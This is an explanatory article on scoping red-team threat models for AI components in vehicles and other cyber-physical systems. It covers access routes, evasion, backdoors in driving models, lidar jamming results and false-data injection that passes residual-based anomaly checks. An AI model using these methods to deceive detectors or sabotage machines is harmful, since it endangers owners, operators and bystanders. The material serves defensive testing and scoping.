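# Threat models for red-teaming AI components in cyber-physical systems: permitted access routes and limits on the attack's effect

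## What does a threat model for an AI-enabled machine have to specify?

A cyber-physical system is a machine or plant in which software reads sensors and drives physical equipment. Examples include cars, drones, factory robots and waterworks. Many now contain AI components, which are parts whose output comes from a trained model, such as the object detector in a car. To find a system's weaknesses, its owner can use a red team, a group of people who attack the system with the owner's permission, acting as a real adversary would.

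Before the attack begins, the owner and the red team write a threat model, which specifies the attacker's assumed goal, knowledge and access, and the effects they will permit. The test's result depends on these assumptions as much as on the team's skill. For example, a team that may enter a vehicle's onboard network and a team that must stay at the roadside can correctly reach opposite verdicts on the same vehicle.

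Engineers had threat models for cyber-physical systems long before those systems used AI. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) lists faked sensor readings, network attacks and misuse by insiders among the older concerns. Once trained models sit between sensing and action, an adversary can also attack the models and their inputs. The survey also stresses timing. A protection relay in a power grid may run on a 4-millisecond cycle, so a deepfake check that needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal is too slow to use in that loop. Attackers of moving machines face similar time limits.

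### From the terrain to the wheels

A driverless off-road vehicle is a good running example because it does every step on board, from sensing its surroundings to steering. *AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes a real one, a one-fifth-scale truck of 11 to 13 kg that drives itself over rocks, roots and dirt at 6 to 10 metres per second.

The chain starts with the surroundings. A lidar measures distance with laser pulses to record the shape of the ground, and a depth camera records its appearance. An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation, and a satellite receiver gives the position when there is reception. The readings then travel over the onboard network, which here means all the links and messages between sensors, programs and motors. AlphaTruck's programs all run on a single embedded computer and exchange data through ROS 2, a common software framework for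 robots.

In the next stage, perception, an off-the-shelf image model rates the passability of the ground in the camera images 24 times a second, and software combines those ratings with depth readings into a bird's-eye map. The lidar feeds a separate elevation map ten times a second. The planner uses the maps to work out where to drive. It generates 600 candidate sequences of steering and throttle, simulates each one two seconds ahead in steps of 0.02 seconds, penalizes each for collisions and bad ground, and builds the next command from the results. Each cycle takes 60,000 simulated steps, and there are 50 cycles a second.

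The controller turns the plan into commands for the motors. On AlphaTruck, one program does the planning and most of the controlling; other vehicles split this work among several programs. The computer clips the steering and throttle values to safe ranges and sends them down a serial cable. The vehicle then moves, so the next camera frame shows a different scene. A component is downstream of everything that comes before it in this chain, so the controller is downstream of the image model.

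Three features of real vehicles complicate the picture for anyone writing a threat model.

- The AI does not sit in one box. AlphaTruck's planner can swap its simple motion formula for a learned model of about 600,000 parameters that predicts how the vehicle will respond. In the software that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built for a larger vehicle, as *Dynamics Modeling using Visual Terrain Features for High-Speed Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (2024) sets out, one map holds both the planning costs and the visual terrain features that a learned motion model looks up under each wheel. A false reading of the terrain could therefore enter the planner twice, once as a wrong cost and once as a wrong forecast of how the vehicle will handle.
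- Perception takes time. The researchers behind *RoadRunner M&M* (2024) put the delay in the laboratory's X-Racer software at 500 milliseconds from sensor data to an estimate of passable ground, and note that it limits the safe speed. At 10 metres per second the vehicle covers five metres in that time.
- Perception errors change the route without any attacker. The developers of *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (2026) found that in their hardest simulated terrain the software could not tell high grass from trees or rocks, and the vehicle took poorer paths as a result. A red team needs a record of such ordinary failures before it can credit a detour to its own attack.

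### From recorded drives to an installed model

The vehicle's image model is produced by a second, slower chain of steps. Vehicles record their drives, and people store, clean and label the recordings. Engineers then train a model on them, convert it to run fast on the onboard computer, and install the file.

In RACER, an off-road driving programme of the US military research agency DARPA, the sensors and computers on each vehicle collected four terabytes of data an hour (DARPA, 2022). *AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin et al., 2019) cites estimates that cleaning, linking and labelling data take up nearly 80% of the time spent developing an AI application. Each of those steps gives people and programs a chance to change what the model will learn.

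Retraining can also be quick. In DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), the programme manager Stuart Young says retraining a model for new terrain takes one day, where earlier systems needed weeks. This helps the operator but leaves less time to notice tampered data before the new model starts driving.

The owner may not control every part of the chain. AlphaTruck's perception models came off the shelf, so third parties did the original data collection and training. The two chains can also overlap. One of AlphaTruck's motion models adapts to the ground as the vehicle drives, using live data on the vehicle's movements. A threat model that assumes training ends before the test begins would miss this case.

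### Four kinds of attack

The standard vocabulary for attacks on trained models comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the 2025 edition of its taxonomy, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Four of their terms recur in work on machines:

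- Evasion means altering the input to a finished model so that its output changes, as when researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and a sign classifier misread them.
- Poisoning means interfering with training, either through the data or through the model itself.
- A backdoor is the product of a poisoning attack after which the model gives the attacker's chosen output whenever a particular pattern appears in its input.
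- Model extraction means working out a model's architecture or parameters, typically by sending it queries and studying the answers.

On the vehicle, evasion works through the sensor-to-action chain and poisoning through the training chain. A backdoor usually needs both, since someone must plant the association during training and later put the pattern in front of the camera. Attackers often use extraction to prepare for another attack.

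One attacker capability in the taxonomy is control over the data that a deployed model receives. An attacker could gain this control by painting a rock or by breaking into the vehicle's computer. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave attacks on the underlying platform to ordinary cybersecurity, which is sensible for a taxonomy of machine learning, but a vehicle's threat model has to cover both routes.

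The threat model should also state the attacker's goal as an effect on the machine. NIST distinguishes attacks on integrity, which force wrong outputs, from attacks on availability, which deny people timely and reliable use of the system. If an attack makes the image model rate firm dirt as dense brush and the vehicle slows to a crawl, it violates the model's integrity, but the effect on the owner is closer to a loss of availability.

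### How much the attacker knows

In a white-box test, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. Vassilev and colleagues call this a very strong assumption and justify it as a way to test against the worst case. A gray-box attacker knows part of this information, such as the architecture but not the parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to send it inputs and read its outputs.

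Hidden-box is the least settled of the four terms, and the NIST taxonomy does not define it. People usually take it to mean that the attacker cannot query the model. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the closest published definition, for a "no-box" setting in which the attacker has no access to the training data or the model's outputs, only a small set of examples that the model would probably classify correctly. For the off-road vehicle, these might be ordinary trail photographs. Treating the two terms as equivalent seems reasonable, though it is an inference.

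A usable threat model records the attacker's knowledge of the model separately from query access, because a one-word label such as "black box" can't describe both. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, warned that researchers used "black box" inconsistently and urged them to spell out the access they allowed. *SoK* (2023), a later review of black-box attacks, treats the ability to query as a separate dimension of the threat model. Suppose a red team has captured a vehicle whose model is encrypted in protected hardware. It can run as many queries as it likes without ever seeing a parameter. Another team, out on the trail, has correctly guessed which off-the-shelf model the builders used and downloaded a copy, so it has every parameter but can't query the vehicle.

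### Route, manipulation and measurement

Descriptions of attacks on machines often fail to distinguish the access route, the point of manipulation and the point of measurement. The access route is how the attacker reaches the system: through the surroundings, the sensor signals, the network, the onboard software, or the training data and model files. The point of manipulation is the part of the system that the attack directly alters. The point of measurement is where the testers measure the result.

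All three can differ in a single attack. Suppose the red team breaks into the vehicle's onboard network and alters camera frames on their way to the image model. The model rates firm dirt as brush, the planner gives the direct line a high cost, and the vehicle slows down. The route was the network, the manipulation was in the camera frames, and the measurement is the vehicle's speed. The case is invented, but the yardstick is not: DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) sets its red team the task of reducing the speed of an autonomous ground vehicle. The table lists that attack with three others that combine route, manipulation and measurement differently:

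| What the attacker does | Access route | Point of manipulation | Point of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places a patterned board beside the trail | Surroundings | The scene in front of the camera | The image model's rating of the ground |
| Breaks into the network and alters images | Network | Camera frames | Vehicle speed |
| Breaks into the network and alters throttle commands | Network | Throttle commands, downstream of the image model | Vehicle speed |
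| Slips mislabelled pictures into the data store | Training data and model files | The training set | The path taken on one type of terrain |

The two network attacks could produce identical speed records, but only the attack on the camera frames gives any information about the image model. A report that gave only the route and the drop in speed would not distinguish the two.

What counts as success also depends on where it is measured. Component-level success means the AI component gives the wrong output the attacker wanted, here a rating of "brush" for bare dirt. System-level success means the whole machine does what the attacker wanted, here driving slowly. The wrong rating may not slow the machine if the planner has an equally good path elsewhere.

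Roboticists face the same problem even without attackers. For *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026), researchers drove a real Clearpath Warthog robot because they thought offline benchmarks could not capture system-level effects such as coordination between modules. Such a drive is a closed-loop test, in which the machine's actions change what its sensors record next. The Warthog went no faster than 2 metres per second, though, and Rana and colleagues observe that at high speed an error in the terrain map causes a crash, while a slower vehicle would only take a detour. The threat model should therefore specify the test speed as well as where measurements are taken.

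### The two scoping questions

A threat model has to specify which access routes the red team may use. If the owner permits only changes to the machine's surroundings, the team can paint, print and place objects, but the test won't show what an intruder on the network could do. If the owner permits every route, the team may spend all its time on a weak password and never learn how the image model handles a strange-looking rock.

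An effect limit is a rule about which parts of the system the attack may directly alter. It could allow altered camera frames and forbid altered throttle commands, even if the attacker has access to both. Writing this rule requires knowledge of the particular machine. On AlphaTruck, a learned motion model may sit inside the planner, in which case a rule that permits attacks on "the AI" and protects "the planner" contradicts itself. Perception and planning also share one graphics processor, so an attack that slows the image model could make the planner miss its 20-millisecond deadline. NIST's taxonomy includes attacks that slow a model without requiring a wrong answer. Whoever writes the effect limit has to decide whether such an attack counts as one on the AI component or on the planner.

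## Through which routes can an attacker reach the AI component, and how realistic is each?

An attacker can reach the image model of an off-road vehicle by painting a rock, aiming a laser at a sensor, getting onto the onboard network, taking over the onboard computer, or tampering with the model before it is installed. Painting a rock requires no access to the vehicle but works only while the rock is in view. Tampering with the model requires access to a data store or a supplier, but can affect every vehicle that loads the altered model. An owner who permits a route should know which of these conditions the red team must meet itself and which will be met for it in the test setup.

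### Four kinds of access to a model

A useful starting list comes from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit has kept updating. The July 2026 release has four kinds of access to a model:

- AI Model Inference API Access: the attacker sends inputs to the model through a programming interface and gets its outputs back.
- AI-Enabled Product or Service: the attacker uses a product with the model inside and learns about the model indirectly, for example from logs.
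- Physical Environment Access: the attacker influences the data at the place where the system collects it.
- Full AI Model Access: the attacker has the architecture, the parameters and the list of classes, as in a white-box test.

These categories describe contact with the model, so they don't correspond exactly to ways into a machine. Painting a rock and aiming a laser at the lidar both count as Physical Environment Access, though they require different equipment. An intruder on the onboard computer might gain query access, full access or neither.

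Attackers can also combine types of access. MITRE describes an adversary who tests an attack on an offline copy of the model, where the owner is unlikely to notice, and later uses it in the physical environment against many devices that run the same model. For an off-road fleet, one captured vehicle could supply the copy, and the attack might be a painted board beside the trail.

ATLAS also grades the maturity of each technique. It grades query access and access through a product as "Realized", and physical access and full model access as "Demonstrated", which is a lower grade. The grades cover all kinds of AI systems, including chatbots, so they are only weak evidence about vehicles.

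### The routes that researchers have tried

Academic work on attacks against driving systems has concentrated on the car's surroundings and sensors. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviews 53 papers, nearly all from 2017 to 2021. Of the attacks in them, 63.0% changed the physical world around the car, 27.8% targeted a sensor, and 11.1%, or six attacks, took a cyber route, which the review defines as one that needs internal access to the driving system, its computer or its development environment. The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, presumably because an attack can use two routes.

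Half of all the attacks altered the surface texture of an object. The reviewers attribute this to a printed pattern being the most direct physical version of the pixel changes that machine-learning researchers were already studying. If they are right, the percentages mostly reflect what was convenient to study and are a poor guide to what an attacker would choose.

The newer review by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, covers 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones. It excludes network attacks by design, so it does not update the figure for the cyber route. Of the 34 kinds of attack in its summary table, under the 2022 definitions, 18 work through patches, projections, objects or the movements of other vehicles, 15 work through signals, and one combines a patch with a sound signal. Because these are counts of kinds of attack, they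 do not replace the older percentages, but they suggest that signal attacks are no longer a minor part of the research.

### Objects in the surroundings

To use this route, the attacker needs a spot near the vehicle's path and something to put there. The attacker can change an object's surface, shape or position. In one attack described in the 2022 *SoK*, a drone held up a board so that a lidar detector missed the vehicle in front. The 2025 *SoK* adds the behaviour of other road users. An attacker can drive a real car along a path chosen to make the victim's software mispredict where that car will go.

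The attacker changes only the scene, while the sensors, network and software keep working as intended. A successful attack by this route is therefore fairly direct evidence of a weakness in how the machine interprets sensor data.

The main limit is that the attacker can't adjust the patch once it is prepared, while the camera's view of it keeps changing as the vehicle moves. Attackers compensate by optimizing the pattern for many distances, angles and lighting conditions. The 2025 *SoK* describes the attack as hard but possible when the vehicle and the target object are moving and far apart. Short distances are also a problem, because an object usually has to appear close to the vehicle to force hard braking, but close objects return more lidar points and are harder to disguise. In one lidar experiment, researchers could hide an object as near as 5 metres, but less successfully the closer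 it came.

A board stays in place without power or an operator, so it can work on every vehicle that passes, but the owner can also find it. A projected image avoids that problem because the attacker can switch it on in short bursts, but the review notes that at least one projector attack needs dark surroundings.

According to a summary on daily.dev, researchers at the 2025 NDSS security conference tested physical attacks from the academic literature on commercial traffic-sign recognition systems. Some attacks worked 100% of the time against a particular function of a particular system, but the results did not generalize. The researchers attribute this partly to a "spatial memorization" design. The name suggests that such a system remembers a sign after detecting it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign would have to succeed from the moment it comes into view.

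### Signals aimed at a sensor

The attacker here needs a transmitter suited to the sensor, a place from which the signal will arrive, and often some knowledge of how the sensor works. The result is a false reading, and its form depends on the sensor. The limits in this table come from the 2025 *SoK*:

| Sensor | Signal | False reading | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Laser, infrared or other strong light | Distorted images, false objects, misread traffic lights | Aim; nearby objects show too much detail to distort easily |
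| Lidar | Laser pulses | Ghost objects, missing objects, wrong position | Angle and distance; fog, heavy rain and snow; checks built into newer sensors |
| Radar | Radio waves | Ghost objects, missing objects, wrong distances or angles | Signal weakens with distance; hiding an object takes a strong signal |
| Satellite receiver | Forged satellite signals | Wrong position or time | Precision often no better than metres; other position sensors may disagree |
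| Motion sensors and camera stabilizers | Sound or electromagnetic interference | False movement, blurred images | Short range and exact alignment; background noise, mounting and shielding |

An attacker can target the same sensor with more than one kind of signal. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) altered a lidar's output with electromagnetic interference, whereas earlier signal attacks had mostly used lasers. The 2025 *SoK* reports that the method can also switch the sensor off. A test rule that bans only "lasers aimed at the lidar" would therefore still allow electromagnetic attacks.

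The line between attacks on the surroundings and attacks on sensor signals also needs care, because the same projector could be used for either. The 2022 *SoK* treats a pattern projected onto a road sign as a change to the physical world and light projected into the lens as a sensor attack.

An attack that seems to rely only on forged signals can also depend on another route. One method forges satellite signals so that the vehicle makes errors when it corrects its lidar data for its own movement. To choose which signals to forge, the attacker needs the lidar image that the vehicle is recording, and the reviewers doubt that a remote attacker would have it. A red team could get the image by breaking into the onboard network, but the threat model should then list both routes.

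Most lidar attacks add fake objects or hide real ones. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) instead attacks a robot's estimate of its own position, which the robot gets by matching successive laser scans. The paper scores how vulnerable that matching is to spoofing, uses the score to guide the attack, and reports the first real-world success on a lidar-equipped robot during long-distance travel. If vulnerability varies from place to place, the choice of test site is part of the access the owner grants.

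A more general weakness is that researchers usually attack one sensor, while real vehicles compare several. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in the 2025 *SoK*, researchers had evaluated only four against a system that combines sensors. An attack that hides an object from the lidar may achieve nothing if the camera still detects the object.

### A laser attack at 60 kilometres an hour

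*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, NDSS 2025) reports the most thorough test of how realistic a signal attack is. Earlier physical tests had reached at most 5 km/h and a range of 15 metres. Sato and colleagues built a roadside device that automatically finds, tracks and aims at the lidar on an approaching car, starting from about 110 metres.

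A human drove the test car, which carried a lidar on its roof, towards a pedestrian four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. The device and the pedestrian each stood 2 metres from the lane, 10 metres apart. The researchers measured how often the object detector lost the pedestrian over the last 70 metres. At 60 km/h, the car takes three seconds to go from 70 metres to 20 metres, which is its braking distance excluding the driver's reaction time.

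The simpler of the two attacks tested works like jamming and needs no knowledge of the lidar's timing. The newer one is for lidars with pulse fingerprinting, which checks whether a returning pulse is the sensor's own, and it requires the attacker to know when the sensor scans each direction. The table gives the results at 60 km/h and how often the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack. The no-attack columns use one set of figures for all speeds, converted here from the published detection rates.

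| Distance to pedestrian | Jamming attack succeeded | Missed with no attack | Attack on fingerprinting lidar succeeded | Missed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

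Between 20 and 40 metres, the detector never missed the pedestrian without jamming and almost always did with it. The car's speed made no clear difference, so aiming at a fast car is evidently feasible.

The result for the fingerprinting lidar is much weaker than the headline suggests. At 20 to 30 metres, the distance that matters most for braking, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in the attack's success to their device, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's pulses. They may be right, but with this detector the experiment can't show much at short range either way. The attack's effect is clear beyond 50 metres, where the detector never missed the pedestrian without the attack.

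Driving software did not control the vehicle in any of these fast runs. The researchers tested it on a small autonomous vehicle running Autoware.ai, a popular open-source driving system. At 5 km/h, the vehicle drove into an inflatable mock car that the jamming attack had hidden; without the attack, it stopped 7 metres short. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a ghost wall and stayed stopped until the attack ended. The ghost wall attack relies on the predictable scan pattern of an older lidar and does not work on newer sensors that randomize their timing.

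The low-speed runs are good evidence that a signal attack can cause a crash but poor evidence about AI components, because the vehicle detected obstacles by Euclidean clustering, which groups neighbouring lidar points by distance and uses no trained model. The fast runs used trained detectors, but these did not control the car.

The study assumes a flat, straight road and a known, constant lidar height, and neither assumption would hold for an off-road vehicle. The device tracks its target only horizontally, but a truck pitching over rocks also moves up and down. Sato and colleagues reply that vertical tracking is not hard at low speed and that vehicles drive fast mainly on flat roads. AlphaTruck, however, drives fast over roots and dirt, so it remains unclear whether the device could track vehicles of its kind. The researchers also concede that their device is expensive and that robotaxi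 companies may have their own countermeasures.

### The onboard and external network

An attacker who can change the messages between the camera and the image model can set every pixel exactly, in any weather and without a line of sight. This avoids all the physical limits of fooling a sensor, but the attacker must first get into the system, which is a major requirement.

Much laboratory work on image classifiers assumes this route without mentioning it. Early attacks slightly changed every pixel of an image. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the US research institute RAND, argues that an adversary is unlikely to be able to inject such noise into a remote sensor. An intruder who edits camera frames in transit could add this noise. Successful attacks on digital images alone are therefore most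 directly relevant to an attacker who is already on the network.

What the intruder can alter depends on the link. A link to the outside may carry commands and software updates, while the onboard links carry sensor data. The 2022 *SoK* describes how an attacker who takes over one program in a vehicle that uses the Robot Operating System (ROS) can modify the messages that pass between components. This applied to Autoware and to versions of Baidu's Apollo driving software up to 3.0. AlphaTruck uses ROS 2, so taking over one program there might let an attacker alter the images, the maps and possibly the motor commands at the same time. The limit on the attack's effect matters a great deal on this route, because access alone no longer confines the team to the AI component.

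The intruder still has to edit images as fast as the system processes them. AlphaTruck's image model rates 24 images a second, so edits that take more than about 42 milliseconds each will create a backlog. Sometimes the delay itself is enough to cause an error. In a trial on recorded driving data for the 2025 *SoK*, a one-second delay in the lidar stream made a detector that combines camera and lidar miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. The *SoK* presents this result, from a single scene, as a proof of concept. It was considering signal attacks, but an intruder who can only delay messages could cause the same mismatch between camera and lidar data.

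Direct evidence on this route is thin because the 2022 review found six cyber attacks and the 2025 review excluded network attacks. The case for its realism rests mainly on what is known about ordinary computer security. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, warns that an adversary may use a system's cyber weaknesses to affect its AI component. It calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, "probably most", adversarial attacks. It also recommends adding attacks on the AI component to traditional security testing, which would test both kinds of weakness together.

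### Onboard software and hardware

Code running on the vehicle's own computer gives an attacker the widest choice of attacks. Depending on its privileges, it can alter sensor data, change the model's parameters or copy the model file for use elsewhere. It can also attack the AI without causing wrong answers, for example by slowing it down. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, lists this and flooding the AI's output with false positives among the new goals of cyber attackers. Some attackers only want information. In one attack in the 2022 *SoK*, a malicious program ran beside the AI components to work out where the vehicle was.

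To place code on the machine, the attacker needs a software flaw, stolen credentials or physical contact with it. An attacker who relies on physical contact can usually compromise only one vehicle at a time. Once the code is in place, the attack no longer depends on distance, weather or line of sight, and the code may remain until someone checks or reinstalls the software.

Attacks that require physical contact can also be hard to classify. In one published attack, the attacker sticks a translucent film with coloured spots onto the camera lens. Shen and colleagues count this as a sensor attack, although the attacker sends no signal and has to touch the vehicle. An owner who permits "sensor attacks" should decide beforehand whether that includes stickers on the lens.

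### Training data, model files and suppliers

An attacker can also act before the model is on the vehicle. To do so, they need write access to the training data or a builder who downloads something they control. Smith and Ingram observe that most organizations rely on public or commercial datasets because collecting and labeling enough data is hard and expensive. Many also start from models that someone else has trained.

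A supplier may deliver a poisoned model, which gives wrong outputs, or a booby-trapped model file, which runs the attacker's code on the computer that opens it, even if the model inside works perfectly. The attacker tampers at a different point in each case, and only the poisoned model exposes a weakness in machine learning. MITRE's *AI Artifacts* entry covers booby-trapped files and notes that one infected file in a shared store may affect many systems.

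Attackers have distributed malicious files outside the laboratory. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 people found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The models exploited a file format that can run code when loaded, and others of the same kind were still appearing a year later despite new safeguards. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python software under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework. The standard installation tool installed the public copy instead of the genuine one, and the malicious copy collected user names and files from developers' machines. These cases show that developers install such files, although none involved a vehicle and the attackers targeted computers and data rather than a model's predictions.

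Poisoning aimed at a machine's behaviour has been shown only in research. In one case in the 2022 *SoK*, researchers planted a backdoor in an end-to-end driving model and triggered it with a pattern on a roadside billboard. Smith and Ingram describe attacks, some on object detectors, in which compressing the model to fit a small onboard computer triggers the hidden behaviour. A red team that tests only the original model would miss this, so it should test the file installed on the vehicle.

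An attacker using this route has to act early, without knowing exactly what the vehicle will meet, and the change has to survive training, testing and conversion. Poisoned data in the data store affects the model again at every retraining, while a poisoned model file lasts only until someone replaces it. That could be soon if retraining takes one day, as DARPA says it does in its RACER programme.

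### Would a capable attacker bother with the AI?

Zhang and colleagues at RAND imagined the US military using AI to search aerial photographs, radar images and intercepted signals for a valuable asset that an enemy wants to hide. They assumed that the enemy must work physically, with paint, stickers or reflective surfaces. They argued that an enemy who could edit the data digitally would already be inside the US network and could do more destructive things from there.

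Their first experiment measured the value of inside knowledge. They trained an image classifier that was right 73% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and attacked it with five levels of information:

| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 65 points |
| Training data and architecture | 63 points |
| Architecture only | 58 points |
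| Training data only | 57 points |
| Neither | 55 points |

Accuracy fell to 18% in the mildest case and to 8%, slightly below chance, in the worst. The study also included drone flights and printed patches to examine the problems of deployment. It concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because attackers need a lot of knowledge, many of the proposed routes are infeasible, and cheaper methods that don't involve fooling the AI often work better.

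The CIFAR-10 figures don't fit the point about knowledge very well. An attacker who knew neither the data nor the architecture still caused 55 of the 65 points of damage, which Zhang and colleagues say would be enough to disrupt operations. But they delivered these attacks digitally, to a simple model, and they warn that results will vary from case to case. Given these results, the case for a low risk depends on how hard it is to get the right pattern in front of the right sensor, at the right distance and for long enough.

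Smith and Ingram express a similar doubt when they say, citing Grosse and colleagues (2024) among others, that academic attacks on AI often take little account of operational considerations and may fail in real-world situations. Citing Apruzzese and colleagues (2023), they add that attacking the AI part of a system by cyber means is often more practical than computing an input to fool it, assuming the attacker has cyber access. Much of the argument depends on that access, which Smith and Ingram see as making the AI an easier target. RAND instead concludes that an attacker with network access has better options than fooling the AI.

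Which view is right probably depends on how much the attacker values concealment. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder could manipulate data subtly and stay in the network. A vehicle with a disabled computer will be repaired and perhaps investigated. If the vehicle instead keeps slowing down for brush that isn't there, it may just seem badly trained, and its owner might tolerate that for months. An attacker who only needs to stop the vehicle once has little reason to go through the image model.

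RAND's remark about cheaper methods suggests a control for any test of the physical route. If a patterned board slows the vehicle by a third, the red team should also try a plain sheet of plywood of the same size. If the plywood slows the vehicle as much, the team has found a weakness in the vehicle that doesn't depend on the pattern.

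## How much should the red team know and control at the start?

Two red teams with the same access route can have very different powers. On an off-road vehicle's network, one team might only be able to record the lidar's messages, while another can rewrite every sensor reading and has a copy of the planner's code. The owner can grant these powers at the start or make the team gain them during the exercise, but the threat model has to list them either way. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how machines regulate themselves, has a compact way to list them.

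### Knowing, reading and altering

Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, place each attack in a space with three axes:

- Model knowledge is what the attacker knows in advance about the plant, its controller and its anomaly detector, the program that raises an alarm when the data look wrong.
- Disclosure is the set of channels the attacker can read. A channel carries the readings of one sensor or the commands to one actuator, such as a pump.
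- Disruption is the set of channels the attacker can alter or block, plus any direct interference with the equipment.

The anomaly detector in this framework uses a model of the plant to estimate what each sensor should show. It raises an alarm when the residual, which is the difference between the actual and estimated readings, exceeds a threshold. An attack is stealthy if the residual stays below that threshold throughout. The table shows what the attacker needs for five attacks.

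| Attack | Method | Model knowledge | Channels read | Channels altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Block data | None | None | The blocked channels |
| Replay | Record normal readings and play them back later | None for the data part | The channels to be replayed | The same channels |
| Bias injection | Slowly add a constant error | How the system and detector respond in the long run | None | Some sensor or command channels |
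| Zero-dynamics | Send false commands whose effects don't show up in the readings | An exact model of the plant | None | All command channels |
| Covert | Send false commands and subtract their predicted effects from the readings | Everything | All | All |

False-data injection is any attack that adds chosen errors to data. The best-known version targets power grids. Teixeira and colleagues place it closest to bias injection, although its attacker knows the grid model perfectly.

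They tried four of these attacks on a laboratory rig with four connected water tanks, two pumps and two sensors. In the replay attack, a thief emptied one tank while old readings replaced the data from one sensor, and the alarm did not go off. The bias attack altered one pump command and one sensor, and a tank overflowed after about 155 seconds, again with no alarm. The zero-dynamics attack emptied a tank in about 25 seconds, and the alarm went off only afterwards. Blocking 90% of the sensor data neither set off the alarm nor changed the water levels much.

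The replay attack still required knowledge of how the tanks were connected. The thief altered only one of the two sensors, so the theft had to affect that sensor without affecting the other. An attacker who can alter fewer channels may therefore need to know more about the system.

### False readings that agree with each other

The power-grid attack shows exactly why the number of channels matters. A grid's control centre can't measure everything directly, so it estimates the state of the grid from meter readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, use the simplified linear model

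z = Hx + e

where z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown state variables, and e is the measurement error. The matrix H describes how each meter responds to each state variable. The control centre calculates the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, giving precise meters more weight:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

Here W is a diagonal matrix of those weights. If the length of the residual z − Hx̂ exceeds a threshold, the control centre concludes that some readings are bad.

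Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by an error c and adds the false signal a = Hc to the readings. Replacing z with z + Hc in the formula for the estimate gives x̂ + c, so the estimate moves by exactly the amount the attacker chose. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before. The false readings are what the meters would have shown if the grid really had been in the false state, so they contain no contradiction for the check to find.

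A small example shows what happens when the attacker can't alter every channel. Three equally precise sensors measure the temperature of one tank and read 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0 degrees. H is now a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the average, 10.0. The residual is (0.1, −0.1, 0), with a length of about 0.14. The attacker adds 2 degrees to one, two or all three readings:

| Sensors shifted by 2 | New estimate | Vector added to the residual | Length of added vector |
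|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10.67 | (4/3, −2/3, −2/3) | 1.63 |
| Two | 11.33 | (2/3, 2/3, −4/3) | 1.63 |
| All three | 12.00 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

With an alarm threshold of 1, the check catches the attacker who shifts one sensor and misses the one who shifts all three. Both have the same knowledge and use the same false signal on each sensor they control.

Shifting two sensors also sets off the alarm, but the control centre's response may then help the attacker. A long-established repair, which Liu and colleagues describe, is to discard the reading with the largest normalized residual and recalculate. In this example, that reading comes from the honest sensor. Once it is discarded, the two false readings agree, so the alarm stops and the estimate settles at 12.0. A red team that recorded only whether the alarm went off would count this attack as a failure.

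Liu and colleagues prove that an undetectable false signal always exists if the attacker controls more than m − n meters. In the example, m − n is 2, so three sensors are enough. In real grids, an attacker can need far fewer than m − n meters, because each state variable affects only a few of them. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, the attacker could usually set one chosen state variable to a false value by altering 10 meters.

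The attacker must also know H, which depends on the grid's layout and changes with maintenance and equipment failures. Liu and colleagues concede that this information is normally available only in well-protected control centres, and that many meters are behind physical barriers.

The linear model also makes the attack look easier than it is. In the more accurate alternating-current model, the readings are z = h(x) + e, where h is a nonlinear function. The false signal must then equal h(x + c) − h(x), which depends on the current state of the grid. *AC False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2024) identifies finding the readings that match the false state as the main obstacle. An attacker who needed only H in the linear case also needs an up-to-date estimate of x here, and probably has to read some channels to get it.

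The same reasoning applies to any machine that cross-checks its sensors. An off-road vehicle can estimate its position from satellite signals, laser scans and measured movement. A forged satellite signal alters only one of these inputs, while an intruder on the onboard computer might be able to alter all three consistently. The access route therefore influences how many inputs the red team can alter.

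### Hiding from a trained detector

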